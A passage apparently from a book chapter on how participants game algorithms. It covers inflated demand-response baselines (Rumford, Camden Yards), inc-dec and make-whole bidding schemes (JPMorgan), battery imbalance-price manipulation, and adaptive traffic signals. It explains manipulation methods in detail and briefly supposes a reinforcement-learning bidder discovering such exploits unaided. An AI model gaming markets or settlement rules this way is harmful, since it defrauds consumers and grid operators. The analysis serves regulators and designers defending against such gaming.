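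### A paper mill and a baseball stadium

The clearest evidence of customers deliberately inflating their baselines comes from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets. Its best-documented case concerns a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, that used about 95 MW and generated nearly all of it on site. The mill's owner, Rumford Paper, accepted the statement of facts in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013).

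The New England grid operator set a new participant's baseline by averaging the power the participant drew from the grid between 7 am and 6 pm on its first five business days. Rumford followed a consultant's plan and turned its generator down during those hours on its five days in July 2007. Its draw from the grid jumped to between 30 and 45 MW just before 7 am and fell back to between 5 and 10 MW just after 6 pm, while the mill's own consumption did not change. Rumford expected to spend $120,000 on replacement power and recover the money within a week.

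Rumford then ran the generator normally again and, through the consultant, offered a reduction on almost every working day until early February 2008. It nearly always offered the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour, which it could accept because it had no lost production to cover. The market price was almost always higher, so the operator accepted the offers. Days with an accepted offer did not count towards the baseline, which therefore stayed at its July level for six months.

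The operator paid $3.34 million for these reductions. Rumford kept 85 per cent, and the consultant and an intermediary shared the rest. FERC's investigators called this fraud, which Rumford neither admitted nor denied. The company agreed to repay its $2.84 million and to pay a $10 million penalty, but it was bankrupt, so FERC accepted $3.04 million to settle both, of which $200,000 was the penalty.

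In August 2013, FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) found that the consultancy, Competitive Energy Services, had also manipulated the market. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) gives the penalties as $7.5 million for the consultancy, $1.25 million for its managing partner and $5 million for a second paper mill, Lincoln. The consultancy denied breaking any rules and, as Tux Turkel reported for a Maine newspaper, blamed a flaw in the scheme's design. The design did make the conduct easy. Rumford stopped making offers in February 2008, when the operator linked the minimum price to fuel costs. That was a month before FERC opened its investigation and five years before the settlement.

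A same-day baseline avoids the frozen average and most of the weather error, but customers can inflate it at short notice. FERC's second *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) concerns Enerwise, a company that sold its customers' load reductions to PJM. One customer was the Maryland Stadium Authority, which owns the Camden Yards baseball park in Baltimore. Enerwise mostly used a method that compared a customer's load during an event with its load in the surrounding hours.

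Stadium staff testified that Enerwise told them in May 2009 to "turn on everything" they could before events. Before a one-hour test that August, the staff switched on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment, then turned them off 15 minutes before the test began. They did the same before three real emergencies in 2010, raising demand while PJM was preparing for shortages. Witnesses saw the lights on during the day when there was no Orioles game, and PJM referred the matter to FERC.

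The test was misleading for another reason. Enerwise had promised a 4.6 MW reduction from the stadium, which depended on running two 1.8 MW generators together. Running both could make them shut down, so an engineer bypassed a sensor for the test, which Enerwise had scheduled itself. The stadium passed, and the engineer restored the original setting afterwards. In a real emergency that summer, 1.8 MW of the promised reduction would have been unreliable.

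Enerwise neither admitted nor denied a violation. It agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty, spend $500,000 on better metering and automatic controls, and give up $20,726 in profit from the unreliable generator. The lights earned no profit because other Enerwise customers had more than covered the company's commitment in the 2009 test, and because PJM refused to use the same-day baseline for the stadium in 2010. The stadium met its 4.3 MW commitment that year under another method.

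These cases prove that companies have inflated baselines, but they don't show how many do. A mill that raised its power draw by 5 per cent would be much harder to notice than one that raised it several times over, or than a stadium that turned on its floodlights when nobody was playing.

### Comparing customers with a control group

A randomised control group sets the baseline from the behaviour of similar customers who did not receive the offer, instead of from the customer's own history. No household can do much to change that group's average, so a household gains nothing by raising its own use. The controller can then learn from the difference between the groups.

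Measuring a small effect takes many customers. Suppose household use has a standard deviation of 1 kW and the real reduction averages 0.1 kW. With 1,000 households in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.09 kW, nearly as large as the effect. With 10,000 in each, it falls to about 0.03 kW. An operator with only one paper mill of a given kind has no control group for it. Customers held back as controls also can't help during a shortage.

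If the operator enrols everybody and randomly leaves some customers out of each event as a control group, those customers may still be inflating their own baselines. Plants called on would use 10 MW, plants left out would use 12 MW, and the comparison would confirm a 2 MW reduction. To detect the inflation, the operator needs a control group of customers who never joined the scheme, as in Anaheim.

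A control group also does not determine what to pay each household. *Go for the Silver?*, a comparison of evaluation methods using field studies of electricity pricing, points out that a rebate requires an estimate for a single household in a single event. Todd, Cappers and colleagues, in *Spillover as a Cause of Bias in Baseline Evaluation Methods*, report that baselines drawn from a customer's highest recent days, with an adjustment for weather, are the best of those in common use but still biased. One cause is spillover, in which the scheme changes what customers do on days without events. This can happen without any attempt to game the scheme. A household that gets used to a warmer living room in summer may save power every day, which lowers its baseline and its rebate. A sensible compromise is to pay individuals by an imperfect baseline and have the controller plan with the control-group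 estimate.

### Agreeing the baseline in advance

The operator can also fix the baseline by contract. In its *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2010), the US consumer protection and competition agency suggested treating demand response as giving customers rights to power. The idea works best if customers have to buy those rights. A plant that wants to sell 2 MW back from a baseline of 12 MW must first pay for 12 MW, so overstating its needs costs it money. But the plant also takes on a risk, because it has to commit before it knows how busy it will be.

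*Unlocking the power of flexibility* (2025), by the British local electricity network operator National Grid DSO, lists four kinds of baseline in use: zero, the capacity of the equipment, a nomination, and a fixed reference. Zero is a simple choice for a standby generator that would otherwise be off, but it would not suit a household, which always uses some electricity.

A nomination is the customer's own forecast, and Britain has recently extended its use. The Demand Flexibility Service pays households and businesses to shift their consumption when the National Energy System Operator (NESO) asks. In undated slides, NESO had written that self-nomination "may not be the best option" for this service. It first proposed to keep a baseline derived from past use for businesses, but dropped that proposal after industry feedback. Ofgem's *Decision to approve amendments to the Terms and Conditions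 related to Balancing* (2026) allowed businesses and weather-dependent renewable generators to nominate their own baselines from 9 April 2026. Households must still use a baseline derived from past use.

Some respondents had warned of gaming. Participants must therefore submit their forecasts before NESO publishes its request, and NESO can audit them and reject figures that don't fit the evidence. Ofgem considered these controls appropriate. They prevent a business from inflating its forecast after it learns of an event, but a business may be able to guess when an event is coming. According to NESO's *Demand Flexibility Service (DFS)* (2025), a review of the previous winter, NESO published requests on 56 days between 27 November and 28 March, or 46 per cent of all days. A business that overstated its forecast every day would have encountered an event almost half the time. NESO's audits will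 have to detect such persistent overstatement by comparing forecasts with metered use on days without events.

Deliveries in the same review are hard to interpret because the baseline is uncertain. NESO accepted offers for 5,450 megawatt-hours and recorded 3,918 as delivered, or 72 per cent. The share rose from 65 per cent in January to 82 per cent in March. NESO says that frequent events made it hard for some providers to establish an accurate baseline early in the season, and that their forecasts then improved. This explanation is plausible, since people start more than 99 per cent of the registered responses by hand and providers were new to the rules. But the delivery figures compare metered use with a baseline, so the same rise could come from larger cuts, better forecasts or higher baselines. The review contains no evidence that providers deliberately inflated their baselines.

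Ofgem also recognised that frequent events can make a baseline unreliable. Days on which a customer provides flexibility to somebody else may not count towards the baseline, and if too many are excluded, the remaining days may no longer represent normal use. Rumford exploited this deliberately, but an honest customer who takes part in many events could also end up with an outdated baseline. Ofgem wants NESO and the local networks to coordinate better rather than change the formula.

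### Charging for what the meter shows

With critical-peak pricing, the utility charges a high price for whatever a customer uses during an event, without reference to a baseline. Using more on other days therefore only adds to the bill. In a field experiment in Texas, Burkhardt, Gillingham and Kopalle (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Information and Pricing*, estimated that such a price cut household consumption by 14 per cent, with air conditioning accounting for 74 per cent of the response. Customers thus respond without a rebate, though differences in climate and design make a direct comparison with Anaheim's 12 per cent unwise.

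Bushnell, Hobbs and Wolak (2009), in *When It Comes to Demand Response, Is FERC Its Own Worst Enemy?*, warned that schemes with "unverifiable baselines" could crowd out customers' response to higher prices. A customer who can earn money from a generous baseline has little reason to accept a tariff with expensive hours. The main cost of critical-peak pricing falls on people who can't cut back, such as someone who is ill at home during a heatwave. A rebate scheme is easier to introduce because it never raises their bill directly, although all customers pay for the rebates in the end.

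An operator that keeps paying for flexibility can write its contracts in terms of measured use. Of the 100 plants in the example, the 60 honest ones go from 10 MW to 8 MW during an event, and the other 40 go from a claimed 12 MW to 10 MW. If each plant promises a maximum draw instead of a reduction, the limits add up to 880 MW. The operator might still overpay the 40 plants, but it can check every limit against a meter, and the controller can plan for 880 MW without data on which plants inflated their baselines.

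## Firms that bid against the dispatch and settlement algorithm

Power plant owners also respond to an algorithm, the one that decides which plants run. In a wholesale market, the owner of each plant bids a quantity of power and the lowest price they will accept for it. The dispatch algorithm takes the cheapest bids first until supply meets demand, and usually pays every accepted plant the price of the highest accepted bid.

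For a small plant that can earn money only in this market, the best bid is its true cost. Suppose running costs €40 per megawatt-hour (MWh). If the price is €60, the plant earns €20 whether it bid €40 or €55. If the price is €45, a plant that bid €55 misses a sale that would have earned it €5, and if the price is €37, a plant that bid €35 has to run at a loss. Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if honesty is every participant's best choice. Under such a rule, an operator can treat bids as costs, and engineers can build a world model from them.

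Real markets also make other payments, for example to relieve an overloaded line, cover the cost of starting a plant, or settle departures from a schedule. A firm that knows the rules for these payments, or can infer them from its own results, will choose the bid that earns the most from all the payments together, so its bids may have little to do with its costs.

### Selling power that the line cannot carry

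Most European countries have a single national day-ahead price, and the algorithm that sets it ignores transmission lines within the country. If the resulting schedule would overload a line, the grid operator tells some plants to produce less and others, beyond the bottleneck, to produce more, which is called redispatch. Some countries, including Britain and the Netherlands, run redispatch as a second market, in which a plant that cuts its output buys back power it has already sold.

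This invented example uses the two-part model from *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it* (Holmberg, 2025). The north of a country uses 200 MW and the south uses 800 MW. The line between them carries at most 300 MW, so the north can generate no more than 500 MW. The north has 400 MW of plants with a cost of €10 per MWh, 200 MW at €30 and 200 MW at €70. The south has plenty of plants at €60.

If every plant bids its cost, the day-ahead algorithm takes 600 MW from the north and 400 MW from the south, at a price of €60. This would put 400 MW on the line, so the operator has to move 100 MW of generation to the south. It pays southern plants €60 for the extra power but gets back only €30 from northern plants, because that is what the marginal plants there save by not running.

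The owners of the €70 plants have sold nothing so far, but they can see that power sells for €60 in the day-ahead market and costs €30 to buy back. If they bid €20 in that market, the algorithm schedules their plants, and they then buy the power back from the operator at €30 per MWh instead of generating it.

| | Honest bids | Strategic bids |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead sales, north | 600 MW | 800 MW |
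| Day-ahead sales, south | 400 MW | 200 MW |
| Planned flow on the 300 MW line | 400 MW | 600 MW |
| Generation the operator must move | 100 MW | 300 MW |
| Cost to the operator per hour | €3,000 | €9,000 |

This is the increase-decrease game, or inc-dec game. The extra €6,000 goes to the owners of the €70 plants, who burn no fuel.

Firms can play this game without market power, which is the ability to move a price. The owner of a single 1 MW plant could earn €30 an hour from it without changing either price. Hirth and Schlecht (2020), in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, reach the same conclusion for perfect competition in their own model, and find that the game makes congestion worse. But firms without market power cannot create congestion on a line that honest bids would leave uncongested, because power would then be worth the same on both sides of the line and there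 would be no price gap to exploit.

Firms also have to predict the congestion. If the line is clear, the owner of a €70 plant may have to run it for €60 and lose €10 per MWh. If the line is overloaded, the owner gains €30 per MWh. The bid is therefore profitable on average if the chance of congestion is above one in four, ignoring the cost of starting the plant.

Either way, the north and south each end up generating 500 MW. But after strategic bids, the operator has to move 300 MW at short notice, when fewer plants can respond. Engineers who had verified a real-time controller on records of honest bids would have prepared it to move 100 MW.

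Investment makes this worse. A plant with a cost of €70 earns nothing in the south but €30 per MWh in the north for standing idle, so investors would build in the north, where the grid least needs it. If they added more than 200 MW, the north could cover all the country's demand, the day-ahead price would fall to €30, and the gaming profit would disappear. Southern plants would sell nothing the day before and wait for the operator to buy from them at €60, so the operator would have to move 500 MW. Holmberg's model assumes that plants can change their output instantly and at no cost, so this outcome is efficient in the model.

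The game's cost in practice is uncertain. Holmberg cites an estimate by the British regulator Ofgem that inc-dec gaming at the border between Scotland and England raised redispatch costs by £19 million to £36 million, while gaming that relied on market power added £106 million to £115 million. This supports critics who think the game would be a much smaller problem if no firm had local market power. More recently, Bloomberg estimated that wind farms that overstate their output and then accept payment for not producing it cost British consumers about £100 million a year. Germany pays plants a regulated cost for redispatch, and Holmberg quotes a forecast that switching to a market would increase the volume redispatched by 300 to 700 per cent.

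Operators can also reduce the price gap by getting more capacity out of the grid. Italy's redispatch costs fell from €1,055 million in 2021 to €63 million in 2022, after the operator installed equipment at critical points, made better use of existing lines and redrew its price zones. Holmberg thinks less gaming contributed to the fall.

The Council of European Energy Regulators' *Paper on redispatching* (2024) warns that zonal markets can create inc-dec opportunities that "rational agents will eventually exploit". According to *Study*, an article from Hirth's university, the Hertie School, firms including Enron exploited such opportunities in California in the late 1990s, and regulators had concluded by 1999 that the market design was flawed. In 2009 California introduced nodal pricing, which sets a separate price at each point of the grid and accounts for transmission limits from the start.

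### JPMorgan and the make-whole payment

Even with nodal pricing, the market price may not cover what a gas plant spends to start up and to run at its minimum output, the lowest level at which it can operate. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) explains that California's grid operator therefore guarantees to cover these costs for any plant it schedules, adding a make-whole payment if market revenue falls short. The operator calculates the shortfall from the plant's bid rather than its actual spending, and the rules let a plant bid up to twice its estimated cost of running at minimum output.

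In 2010 a JPMorgan subsidiary controlled two old gas units at Huntington Beach in California. They cost about $45 per MWh to run at minimum output, while day-ahead prices averaged $30 to $35, so for eight months they rarely ran and lost money. In September, the firm began bidding in a new way. FERC's settlement order of July 2013 sets out the method, with these figures for one of the units:

1. The firm priced the first 91 MW, the unit's minimum output, at $8,199 an hour. This was about $90 per MWh, the highest bid that the rules allowed.
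2. It priced the remaining output, up to about 225 MW, at −$30 per MWh, the lowest bid allowed. An hour at full output therefore appeared to cost $8,199 − 134 × $30 = $4,179, or less than $19 per MWh, and the algorithm often scheduled the unit.
3. On the day itself, the firm offered to buy back everything above the minimum at about 120 per cent of the day-ahead price. This was meant to be slightly above the real-time price, so that the algorithm would accept and turn the unit down to 91 MW.
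4. The operator then paid the full $90 per MWh for the minimum output, and the firm kept its market revenue for the same power.

The last step depended on a factor in the make-whole formula for how much of its scheduled output above the minimum a unit had produced. Turning the unit down to 91 MW made this factor zero. The negative bids that had made the unit look cheap would normally have reduced the make-whole payment, but with the factor at zero they had almost no effect on it.

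On 22 September 2010, one of the units earned the following:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead sales | $143,930 |
| Power bought back | −$71,968 |
| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| Make-whole payment | $159,987 |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 |

Over six months the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and collected $34.6 million in make-whole payments. According to an internal spreadsheet, similar bids could earn the firm $1.5 billion to $2 billion from its California plants by 2018, assuming the operator kept responding to the bids as before.

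In March 2011, the operator asked FERC for a rule change to block the method, and the firm turned to other features of the software. The day-ahead algorithm planned one day at a time and accounted for how fast a plant can reduce its output. From April, the firm bid −$30 for the last hours of one day, which got its plants scheduled at high output. It then bid $999 for the first two hours of the next day. The plants could not stop immediately, so the algorithm had to schedule them while they slowed down, and the operator paid $999 per MWh for power with a market price of about $12.

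A similar plan in the Midwest failed because an operator noticed it and overrode the software. Once the market had scheduled a plant in Michigan for the last four hours of a Sunday, the firm raised the plant's declared minimum running time from four hours to 20 and most of its Monday prices to $1,000. The software would have kept the plant running and paid about $2.5 million for power that needed $123,000 of gas. On another occasion, the Midwest's software withheld the make-whole payments the firm was hoping for, and the firm lost $139,000 in a day.

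FERC's investigators counted 12 strategies, ten of which the firm began during the investigation. The two grid operators had to request five urgent rule changes in response. In the settlement, the firm agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in profits, of which $124 million went to customers in California and $1 million to customers in the Midwest. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations. California ISO's press release, *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013), credits the operator's market monitors with detecting the bids. The investigators also concluded that the −$30 bids had displaced other plants and distorted prices. Bidding records from those months are therefore an unreliable measure of what any of the plants cost to run.

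### One minute that sets the price for fifteen

The Dutch oscillations showed that battery owners can destabilise a grid unintentionally. Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* whether an owner could also profit from deliberately worsening an imbalance. The opportunity arises because the price depends on the reserves used in each minute, while the owner settles only its total imbalance for the quarter-hour.

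Their model has two levels. At the upper level, the owner of a 10 MW battery decides how much to charge or discharge in each minute so as to maximise

imbalance price × net energy delivered

with the net energy fixed in advance. At the lower level, the operator buys the cheapest reserves that cover the imbalance, including whatever the battery adds to it, and this determines the price. Karimi Madahi and colleagues replace the operator's decision with the mathematical conditions that any cheapest solution must satisfy. This turns the two levels into a single optimisation problem, whose solution is the owner's best plan against the operator's algorithm. They used Belgian and Dutch data from 2023 and compared each plan with a battery that moves the same energy at a steady rate.

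On the evening of 25 March 2023, Belgium had a small power surplus, and the battery was to absorb 2.6 MW on average. In the best plan, it charges in every minute except the seventh, when it discharges at its full 10 MW. That was already the minute in which the operator was using the most reserves to remove surplus power. The discharge forces the operator to accept more extreme bids, and the price for the quarter hour falls from −€85 to −€351 per MWh. At a negative price, the operator pays those who take power, so the battery earns more for all the energy it absorbs. The published gain of €692.90 seems to count 2.6 MW for a quarter of an hour as 2.6 MWh instead of 0.65 MWh, so the correct figure would be about €173.

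The other Belgian plan relies on manual reserves staying on until the end of the quarter hour once the operator calls on them. Charging steadily at 8.9 MW would turn a small surplus into a shortage and cost the owner €305. If the battery first discharges for a minute, the operator calls on manual reserves to reduce the surplus. The battery can then charge heavily without reversing the imbalance, and the owner makes €195.

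In the Netherlands, one plan again triggers extreme bids by charging the battery in the 14th minute of a quarter hour in which it delivers power overall. The battery makes the imbalance worse in almost every minute of that period, but the settlement rules still reward the owner. The remaining plan avoids the Dutch two-price rule, which is meant to penalise overshooting. The battery stays idle in the minutes when the grid is nearly balanced, so the operator never has to use reserves in the opposite direction, and it discharges in the sixth minute to push the price down. The owner gains €550 compared with steady operation.

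These plans require perfect knowledge of the coming imbalance and of every reserve bid. Karimi Madahi and colleagues also picked the quarter hours to illustrate each strategy, so the gains do not show what a real owner could earn in a year, but they do show that the rules leave room for gaming. The effect on the grid is clearest in the first example, where the battery adds 12.6 MW to the surplus in the seventh minute compared with steady charging.

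Karimi Madahi and colleagues suggest settling every five minutes, or counting how many minutes a battery helped. With five-minute settlement, the same plan would earn the extreme price on only about a tenth as much energy, because the discharge would cancel most of the charging in the same five-minute period. The owner could recover some of the profit by charging faster in the other four minutes, but this could turn the surplus into a shortage.

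### When bidders or the dispatcher learn

JPMorgan's traders found their strategies partly by trial and error. They could not see other firms' bids, but a daily report showed them which of their own bids the algorithm had accepted and at what price. FERC's investigators concluded that, by testing strategies and studying the results, the firm could usually predict what the software would do. Keeping the algorithm secret would therefore have given only limited protection.

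A bidding program could run the same kind of search by reinforcement learning, without understanding why it received a make-whole payment. It would get one round of results a day from a day-ahead market and 96 from imbalance settlement. In Lips and Lens's 2025 simulation, the firms that learned from experience chose only whether to respond to an imbalance, so they could not manipulate the price. Karimi Madahi and colleagues point out that earlier studies of profitable battery control, including two from 2024 that used reinforcement learning, ignored what happens within the quarter hour. A program trained in a model that leaves this out cannot discover the trick with the seventh minute, though it might if it continued to learn on the real market.

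Learning programs could also make enforcement harder. FERC's anti-manipulation rule requires proof of a guilty state of mind, and in the JPMorgan case the evidence included a presentation about a strategy that captured make-whole revenue. A company whose program found the same bids by itself might have no such document.

Replacing the fixed dispatch rule with an AI system trained on past bids could make gaming easier or harder, depending on how the operator uses what the system learns. Suppose the market price is €60 per MWh, and a plant with a cost of €40 has always bid honestly, but only because the old rule did not use its bids against it. The new dispatcher estimates each plant's cost from its bids and pays that cost plus €5. On past records, this saves €15 per MWh. Once the operator deploys the dispatcher, the plant has a reason to bid €55 and collect €60 as before, so the saving vanishes.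 The dispatcher may also choose the wrong plants. If another plant has a cost of €50 and bids €52, it now runs ahead of the cheaper plant.

A learning system could be better than a fixed rule at detecting plants that look cheap but turn out to be expensive. It would have to predict the total payment to each plant, including any make-whole payment, instead of adding up bids. It could not have learned about the problem with the Huntington Beach units from records before September 2010, but a few days of results might have been enough, and the bidding method used there ran for six months. If a firm kept changing its strategy, however, the system would always be learning from the previous one.

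Engineers can search a fixed rule for loopholes before firms find them. Karimi Madahi and colleagues could calculate the best plan against the operator because the operator's decision was a simple optimisation problem with known conditions for a solution. A large neural network has no comparably simple description, so engineers would have to test it against simulated bidders, which may be less inventive than real ones. It is probably safer to keep dispatch and settlement fixed and use the learning system to alert people to unusual payments.

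### Rules that reward honest bids

Another approach is to remove the reason for strategic bids. In the two-part example, nodal pricing would set a price of €30 in the north and €60 in the south. A plant with a cost of €70 could then sell power in the north for only €30, the same price it would have to pay to buy it back. Holmberg shows that wherever firms play the inc-dec game in his model, every consumer would be better off with nodal prices. He also reports that the game has become less of a problem in the United States since markets there adopted nodal pricing. European governments have been reluctant to follow, mainly because customers in different regions would pay different prices.

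JPMorgan's strategies, however, came after California changed to nodal pricing. A price per megawatt-hour cannot always cover the cost of starting a plant, so the operator needed a separate payment, and the firm bid to collect it. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction is a more general method that also handles such costs. The operator chooses the plants with the lowest total bid and pays each one the amount by which the total cost of the other plants' bids would rise if that plant were absent. A plant's own bid affects whether it runs but not what it receives if it does, so a single bidder cannot gain by lying.

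Two bidders can profit by misreporting their costs together. Suppose the operator needs 100 MW for an hour. One large plant can supply all of it at a cost of €5,000, and two small plants can each supply half at a cost of €3,000. If all three bid their true costs, the operator chooses the large plant and pays it €6,000, the cost of the alternative. If both small plants instead bid zero, the operator chooses them and pays each €5,000, because it would need the large plant if either were missing. The operator then spends €10,000 instead of €6,000, and the power costs €6,000 to produce instead of €5,000. A company that owned both small plants could do this without colluding with anyone.

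Proofs of honest bidding also cover only the payments and choices in the model. *Analysis of a capacity-based redispatch mechanism* (2025) examines a scheme that would prevent inc-dec gaming by paying participants for being available for redispatch, whether or not the operator calls on them. It finds that the availability payment gives participants a reason to change their electricity consumption, so the scheme is still open to undesirable behaviour. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues, 2025) proposes less generous imbalance prices for firms that help the national balance but overload a local line. This reduced unexpected peaks in a simulation of part of the Dutch network. But the price would depend on a local congestion forecast, which a firm with enough batteries or chargers in the area might be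 able to influence.

FERC's rule prohibits fraud in general, to be judged case by case. Its order against JPMorgan repeats an earlier statement that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive". The general rule lets FERC act against a method nobody had foreseen. A verifier cannot do this, because a proof needs a definite set of possible bids. The set can include every bid that the software accepts, just as the proof in the battery example covered every response between 0 and 1. It would then have included the bids of −$30 and $999, all of which were within California's limits.

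## Drivers who change route when traffic signals adapt

Drivers can undo a traffic signal's timing just by taking the quickest route, without knowing that an algorithm sets it, whereas firms that game a power market have to study its rules.

Many cities have traffic-responsive signals, which use detectors in the road to measure traffic on each approach and give more green time to the busier ones. *The myth of traffic-responsive signal control* (Evers and Proost, 2015) reports that one such system, SCOOT, runs in more than 250 towns and cities. Extra green time shortens the wait on a route, so drivers move to it from other routes. The detectors then record more traffic there, and the signals give it even more green time.

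Richard Allsop pointed out in 1974 that signal timing has to allow for drivers' choice of route. Smith (2009), in *Intelligent Control of Urban Road Networks*, wrote that there was still no reliable automatic procedure for finding a timing change certain to benefit the whole network once drivers had responded.

### User equilibrium and system optimum

Traffic engineers describe route choice with two principles that Wardrop published in 1952 (Ghali, 1991, *Assignment and control in road traffic networks*). In a user equilibrium, all the routes in use between two places take the same time and no unused route would be quicker, so no driver can gain by switching. In a system optimum, the average journey time is as short as possible. This may require some drivers to take a slower route for the benefit of the others, so the optimum will not usually last when drivers choose their own routes.

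Because the two differ, a faster road can make everyone's journey longer. Smith illustrates this with a network that Braess devised in 1968. Six units of traffic can take either of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, where the travel time is ten times the flow, and a wide road, where it is 50 plus the flow. With three units on each route, every journey takes 30 + 53 = 83. A new link, with a travel time of 10 plus its flow, then lets drivers use both narrow roads. Drivers switch to it until each of the three routes carries two units, and every journey now takes 92.

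If engineers reduce the link's fixed time from 10 to 0, journeys lengthen to about 99. If they raise it to 23, nobody uses the link and journeys take 83 again. A controller that tries to reduce delay for the traffic now on the link will therefore make journeys longer.

### Retiming signals until they settle

Repeatedly timing the signals for the current traffic and then waiting for drivers to adjust can make a network perform worse, even though it is the obvious way to allow for route choice. Dickson (1981) showed this with a simple example in *A note on traffic assignment and signal timings*. Taale (2008), in *Integrated Anticipatory Control of Road Networks*, reports that the travel time on each of Dickson's roads was a linear function of the flow plus a term for the wait at the junction. The example here has the same form but invented numbers.

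Every hour, 1,000 cars travel to the same destination. Route 1 is short but easily congested, and route 2 is longer but wider. They meet at a signal with a two-minute cycle. If x is the share of cars on route 1 and G is the share of the cycle in which route 1 has a green light, the journey times in minutes are:

route 1: 3.6 + 4x + (1 − G)²

route 2: 6 + (1 − x) + G²

The last term is the average wait at the signal. A car on route 1 arrives on red with probability 1 − G. If it does, it waits half the red period on average, or 1 − G minutes. Evers and Proost use the same formula, which assumes that queues clear as soon as the light turns green.

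For any given x, total waiting is lowest when G equals x, meaning each route's share of green time matches its share of the traffic. Suppose the engineers start with equal green times, wait until both routes take equally long, and then retime the signal for the flows they observe.

| Timing | Green share, route 1 | Traffic share, route 1 | Average wait (seconds) | Journey time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
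| Start | 50% | 68% | 15.0 | 6.57 |
| First retiming | 68% | 75% | 11.5 | 6.71 |
| Second retiming | 75% | 78% | 10.3 | 6.78 |
| Third retiming | 78% | 79% | 9.9 | 6.82 |
| Settled | 80% | 80% | 9.6 | 6.84 |
| Best timing | 20% | 56% | 22.6 | 6.48 |

The engineers calculate that the first retiming will cut the average wait by about two seconds, which is correct for the traffic they observed. But more drivers then move to route 1, and the average journey becomes eight seconds longer. The same thing happens at each later retiming, by smaller amounts.

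The process settles when both G and x are 80 per cent. The engineers then have no reason to change the signal, and drivers have no reason to change route. This timing is performatively stable because it is the best one for the traffic it produces. The performatively optimal timing gives route 1 only 20 per cent of the green time and reduces the 1,000 cars' total travel time from 114 hours to 108.

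Measuring only the waits at the junction would miss the loss. Between the start and the settled point, the average wait falls by more than a third, but the average journey gets 16 seconds longer. The timing with the shortest average journey also has the longest waits in the table.

To find the best timing, the engineers need to know how route choice responds to G. The two routes take equally long when x = 0.48 + 0.4G. Raising G by a small amount therefore moves 0.4 times that amount of traffic off route 2. This shortens the drive on route 2 by 0.4 minutes per unit of G but lengthens the wait there by 2G minutes per unit. The two effects balance when G is 0.2, which gives the shortest total time on route 2. Because both routes take the same time, this timing is also best for everyone else.

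No signal timing can produce the system optimum in this example. At the optimum, route 1 carries 42.5 per cent of drivers and gets 42.5 per cent of the green time, and the average journey takes 6.28 minutes. But route 1 would take 5.63 minutes and route 2 would take 6.76, so drivers would switch to route 1.

Evers and Proost make a general argument that a traffic authority should anticipate how drivers will respond to its signals. They treat the authority and the drivers as players in a game in which one side moves first. An authority that anticipates the response could always choose the timing at which responsive signals would settle, so it can do at least as well as those signals and may do better. In their model, where only one route suffers from congestion, the best timing gives one route a permanent green light, which closes the other. On a real street, other people would need to use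 the closed route.

Their model also has a constant, known number of drivers, and they acknowledge that random changes in traffic would favour responsive signals. Engineers could perhaps combine the two approaches by setting the average split to account for route choice and using the detectors to adjust it from one cycle to the next.

A timing rule may also work at one level of traffic and fail at a slightly higher one. Smith analyses two identical routes with a signal that divides green time in proportion to flow. Suppose the junction can pass 30 cars a minute, and each extra car per minute on a route adds 0.6 seconds to the drive along it. By Smith's formula, evenly divided traffic stays that way as long as the total is below 24 cars a minute, so a test at 20 would not reveal a problem. Above 24, a route that happens to be slightly busier gets more green time, its wait shortens, and eventually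 all the drivers switch to it.

### Smith's P0 policy

Retiming signals for current traffic can also reduce the number of cars a network can carry. In another of Smith's examples, route 2 is longer than route 1 but twice as wide at the junction. With a permanent green light, say, route 1 could pass 1,800 cars an hour and route 2 could pass 3,600. If route 1 has more traffic and longer waits, a signal that minimises delay will give it more green time. More drivers then choose route 1, and this continues until route 1 has all the traffic and all the green time. The junction can now pass only 1,800 cars an hour, half of what it could pass if everyone used route 2.

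Smith had proposed a different rule, called P0, in 1979. It multiplies the delay on each approach, d, by the approach's saturation flow, s, which is the rate at which cars cross the stop line while the light is green. The signal moves green time towards the approach with the higher result until the two are equal:

s₁d₁ = s₂d₂

Since route 2 is twice as wide, cars on route 1 have to wait twice as long. Suppose route 2 also takes a minute longer to drive. In light traffic, waits are short and everyone takes route 1. The routes take equally long when waits reach two minutes on route 1 and one on route 2. If waits grow longer, route 2 becomes quicker and drivers move to it, so heavy traffic ends up on the wider road.

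Smith proved that, under fairly general conditions, P0 maximises the capacity of a whole network of signals. This result is valuable for verification because all it assumes about drivers is that they move towards quicker routes. Engineers do not have to measure how strongly drivers respond, whereas they did have to measure this for the battery owners. But the result can fail when queues take up road space, even if the roads have plenty of room for them.

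P0 does not guarantee the shortest journeys either. In the worked example, if both approaches are equally wide, it makes the two waits equal and so keeps the green time evenly divided. Journeys then take 6.57 minutes, compared with 6.84 after repeated retiming and a best possible 6.48.

P0 also does not always lead to the same result for the same amount of traffic. In *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices*, Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues (2025) studied a short route that takes 30 seconds without delays and a long one that takes 60, with the long route again twice as wide. When drivers use both, P0 requires the wait on the short route to be double the wait on the long one, and equal journey times require it to be 30 seconds longer. The waits must therefore be 60 seconds on the short route and 30 on the long one, so every journey takes 90 seconds.

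At some moderate traffic levels, the researchers found a second stable outcome, in which everyone takes the short route and journeys are quicker. Which outcome occurs depends on earlier traffic. Drivers stay on the short route as traffic builds towards a peak. Once they have spread across both routes, they stay spread out for a while as traffic falls, so journeys take longer than at the same traffic level before the peak.

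These results came from F. V. Webster's standard delay formula, and another formula gave a similar pattern. With a third formula, the result depended on the settings. Settings common in the United States gave one outcome at each traffic level, while settings often used in Japan gave two stable outcomes at some levels. With the Japanese settings, journeys were slowest when everyone took the short route.

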